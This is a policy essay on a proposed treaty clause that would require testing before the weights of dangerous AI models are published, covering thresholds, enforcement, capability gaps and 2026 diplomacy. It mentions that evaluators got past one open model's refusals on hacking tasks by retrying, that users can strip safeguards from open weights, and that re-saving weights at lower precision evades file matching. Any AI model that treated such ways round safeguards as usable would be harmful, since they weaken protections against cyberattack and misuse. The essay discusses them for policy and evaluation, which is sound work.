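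The EU AI Act does not prohibit publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk. But it requires the developer to reduce that risk, which may be hard to show when any user can remove the safeguards, so the requirement could discourage some releases. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this comes too late once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. A treaty could follow the Act in regulating open models more lightly unless they pose systemic risk, but it would also have to require a decision on whether the weights can be published before they are released.

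### A clause on first releases

An agreement could put that decision in a clause like this one:

1. Each member forbids everyone in its jurisdiction, including its own agencies, to give the weights of a restricted model to anyone who is free to pass them on. The ban includes any file from which a user could easily rebuild the weights.
2. A developer must submit a model for testing before publishing it if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, if it is adapted from a restricted model, or if the testing institute has specific evidence of danger.
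3. A model is restricted if, without its safeguards, it gives people much more help with a listed catastrophic task than the best weights that were public when the agreement took effect.
4. The member's testing institute decides within 30 days. Another member's institute may repeat the tests, and the developer may challenge a refusal in court.
5. Nobody commits an offence by keeping, using or copying weights that were public before the agreement or have since become widely available.
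6. Papers, source code and hosted access remain free. Approved researchers may study restricted weights on secure machines.
7. Large hosting sites check that models above the compute line have clearance, and quickly remove restricted files that an authority identifies.
8. Members review the tasks and limits every six months. An urgent change applies at once but lapses after 30 days unless members confirm it.

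The words about rebuilding the weights close an easy loophole. A developer who has adapted a public model can publish a small file containing only the changes, which any user can combine with the original. Without those words, the developer could claim never to have published the dangerous model, since it did not appear online as a single file.

A rule on publishing weights can set its threshold by capability, which is a better measure than compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability too, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testers can examine a trained model before its developer publishes it, so compute only has to determine which models need a test. Compute is a rough filter because a specialised biology model may need far less than 10^25 FLOP. The institute can therefore call in smaller models when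 it has evidence that they should be tested.

The fixed comparison date matters because it keeps the limit from rising with each release. The hypothetical American statute discussed above restricts a model that raises people's success on a dangerous task by 15 percentage points over the best downloadable model. If the best downloadable model brings them to 20%, a developer may publish one that brings them to 34%. That model becomes the new comparison, so the law would allow the next release to reach 48% and the one after that 62%. With a fixed comparison date, the limit would stay at 35%. Members would need to raise it if a country outside the agreement published a much stronger model, because holding back weaker ones would then achieve little.

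Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests that show what clause 3 might involve. In one, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The network has no active defenders, so success in this test overstates the danger to a well-guarded company. Testers should also try hard to get each model's best performance. AISI did not do this for the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

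Governments may be tempted to approve their own companies' models. Tests by a second institute would help, and so would publication itself, because rivals can then test the weights and expose a lenient decision. Outsiders can't check a refusal as easily, which is a good reason to allow appeals to a judge. Members would also worry about showing unreleased models to foreigners. In its draft, MIRI suggests letting inspectors work at the developer's site but forbidding them to take away storage devices.

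A duty on sites not to host restricted models would have only a modest effect. Sites cannot rely on recognising exact copies of a banned file, because saving the weights at lower precision changes the file but barely weakens the model. The duty also would not reach file-sharing networks that no company runs. It would, however, keep a restricted model off the sites most people use, which helps in the first days after a leak.

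The last paragraph borrows its 30-day limit from MIRI's draft. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a precedent for regular revision, because its members can tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. This is harder in the United States, where the federal appeals court in Washington refused in 2006 to treat later decisions by the Protocol's members as binding law. Congress would have to authorise an agency to adopt each revision by regulation.

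China could implement the clause by making its proposed automatic licence discretionary for restricted models. The EU could add those models to its control list or amend the AI Act.

### How long it would hold

Breaches would be easy to detect, because a developer cannot secretly publish a model to the whole world. By contrast, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because governments could not detect them reliably. It may be hard to prove who published the weights, since a government could let a laboratory leak them deliberately and blame a thief. Members would therefore need to require good security for restricted models, which the clause above does not do.

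Punishing a breach of the agreement would not undo the release of the weights. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea withdrew. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, since each state has to build its own, but a single release of weights makes them available to everyone.

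How long an agreement could delay publication depends largely on which countries stay out. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These figures concern training, but they are a reasonable guide to publication, because a country outside the agreement cannot publish a model it cannot make or steal. An agreement between the two countries would therefore probably delay publication much longer than an American rule would, but neither would delay it indefinitely.

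Training a model of a given ability also takes less computing each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in four years. A thousand H100s could do that in roughly two weeks, so many more organisations could train and publish an equivalent model.

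AISI's tests show that, without an agreement, open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by only months. On 70 tests of specific hacking skills, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, using outside data.

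The gap between open and closed models may not stay this small. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match them after the usual delay, which would mean equivalents appearing between August and November. RANE's view that GLM-5.2 had almost caught up with Mythos seems inconsistent with AISI's measurements, which are more convincing because AISI ran the tests and published the comparison.

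A delay of four to seven months helps if defenders use it. A software company with access to the best closed model can find and fix flaws in its own products before criminals get a similar tool without safeguards. Browsers and phones often update themselves within weeks, but a hospital may take a year to update a scanner, or never do it if the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device. The delay helps less against biological threats, because developing vaccines or persuading every DNA supplier to screen orders usually takes years. Extending the delay from half a year to two and a half years would help the slower defenders most.

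The delay is of almost no use to a defender who cannot use the closed model. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off any hospital or power company abroad that was using them to find weaknesses. A treaty that kept strong weights private would make countries more dependent on a few suppliers. Those countries would want guaranteed access in return, much as non-nuclear states wanted access to peaceful nuclear technology under the NPT. Members could promise one another's hospitals and utilities access to the best defensive tools and agree not to cut them off during unrelated disputes. Without that promise, India and Brazil would probably have little reason to join.

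### Objections to limits, and the reply

Many of the objections start from this dependence. Microsoft posted an industry letter in July 2026 that defended open models, partly because outside researchers can examine them for flaws. Users can also keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can later change or withdraw it. AISI accepts these benefits and uses open weights in its own safety research. The benefits also give governments a kind of sovereignty, because a ministry that runs an open model does not need to trust a company in California or Beijing, or the government that regulates that company.

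Opponents of limits also fear that large companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Testing costs money, and officials who consult the leading developers may come to share their view of what is dangerous. This worry is fair, and companies have commercial interests on both sides of the debate. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Microsoft rents out computers on which customers run open ones.

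Dario Amodei's reply for Anthropic concerned only the few models that might be dangerous, which he wanted outside testers to identify. The main argument for treating such models differently when their weights are open is that nobody can undo the release or keep the safeguards in place. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

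The low cost of attacks using open models adds to the concern. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could afford many attempts at that price.

The two sides agree about most models. Few people want to restrict a translation model or a small chatbot, and few would defend publishing a model that reliably helped untrained people start a pandemic. The sides disagree about how likely such a model is and whether governments can be trusted to recognise it. Public tests, a judge and a narrow list of catastrophic tasks would partly address the concern about trusting governments, but they would not satisfy a government that wants its own copy of the best model, whatever its dangers, because it does not trust the countries that have one.

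### Talks in 2026

No government appears to have proposed a clause like this one. The United States and China endorsed a text about open models in July 2026, when the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) issued a joint statement in Chengdu. It supported open-source AI with "strong security assurance" and respect for data protection and intellectual property, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Security assurance could include testing before release, but the statement sets no limit and mainly encourages open-source AI.

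Open-source risks were expected to come up in the September talks between the US and China, according to the headline of *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the officials who met that month instead proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China was meanwhile using open models to win over other countries, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), so it had little reason to volunteer limits on them.

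During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the subject as AI's risks and benefits and does not mention weights. In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said technical talks had taken place but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

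The U.S.-China dialogue could still address open weights. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent included pre-release checks on advanced systems in the expected American agenda. China's public summary did not list these checks, and the two governments had not explained what kind of incident would require a warning. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, also suggested that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on those requirements would apply at the same stage as a clause on publishing weights, even if it did not mention weights.

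Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would have four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good and is kept away from "bad actors". The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention weights or open models. The last aim could justify limits on releasing them, and independent checks could provide the tests for applying those limits, but a government could sign up to all four aims and still allow every open release.

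The Compact faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), which summarised a Politico report. Adding a ban on publishing some weights would make agreement harder, particularly for China. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. If those standards include a common test for dangerous abilities, governments could start testing open models before agreeing on what to do with those that fail.
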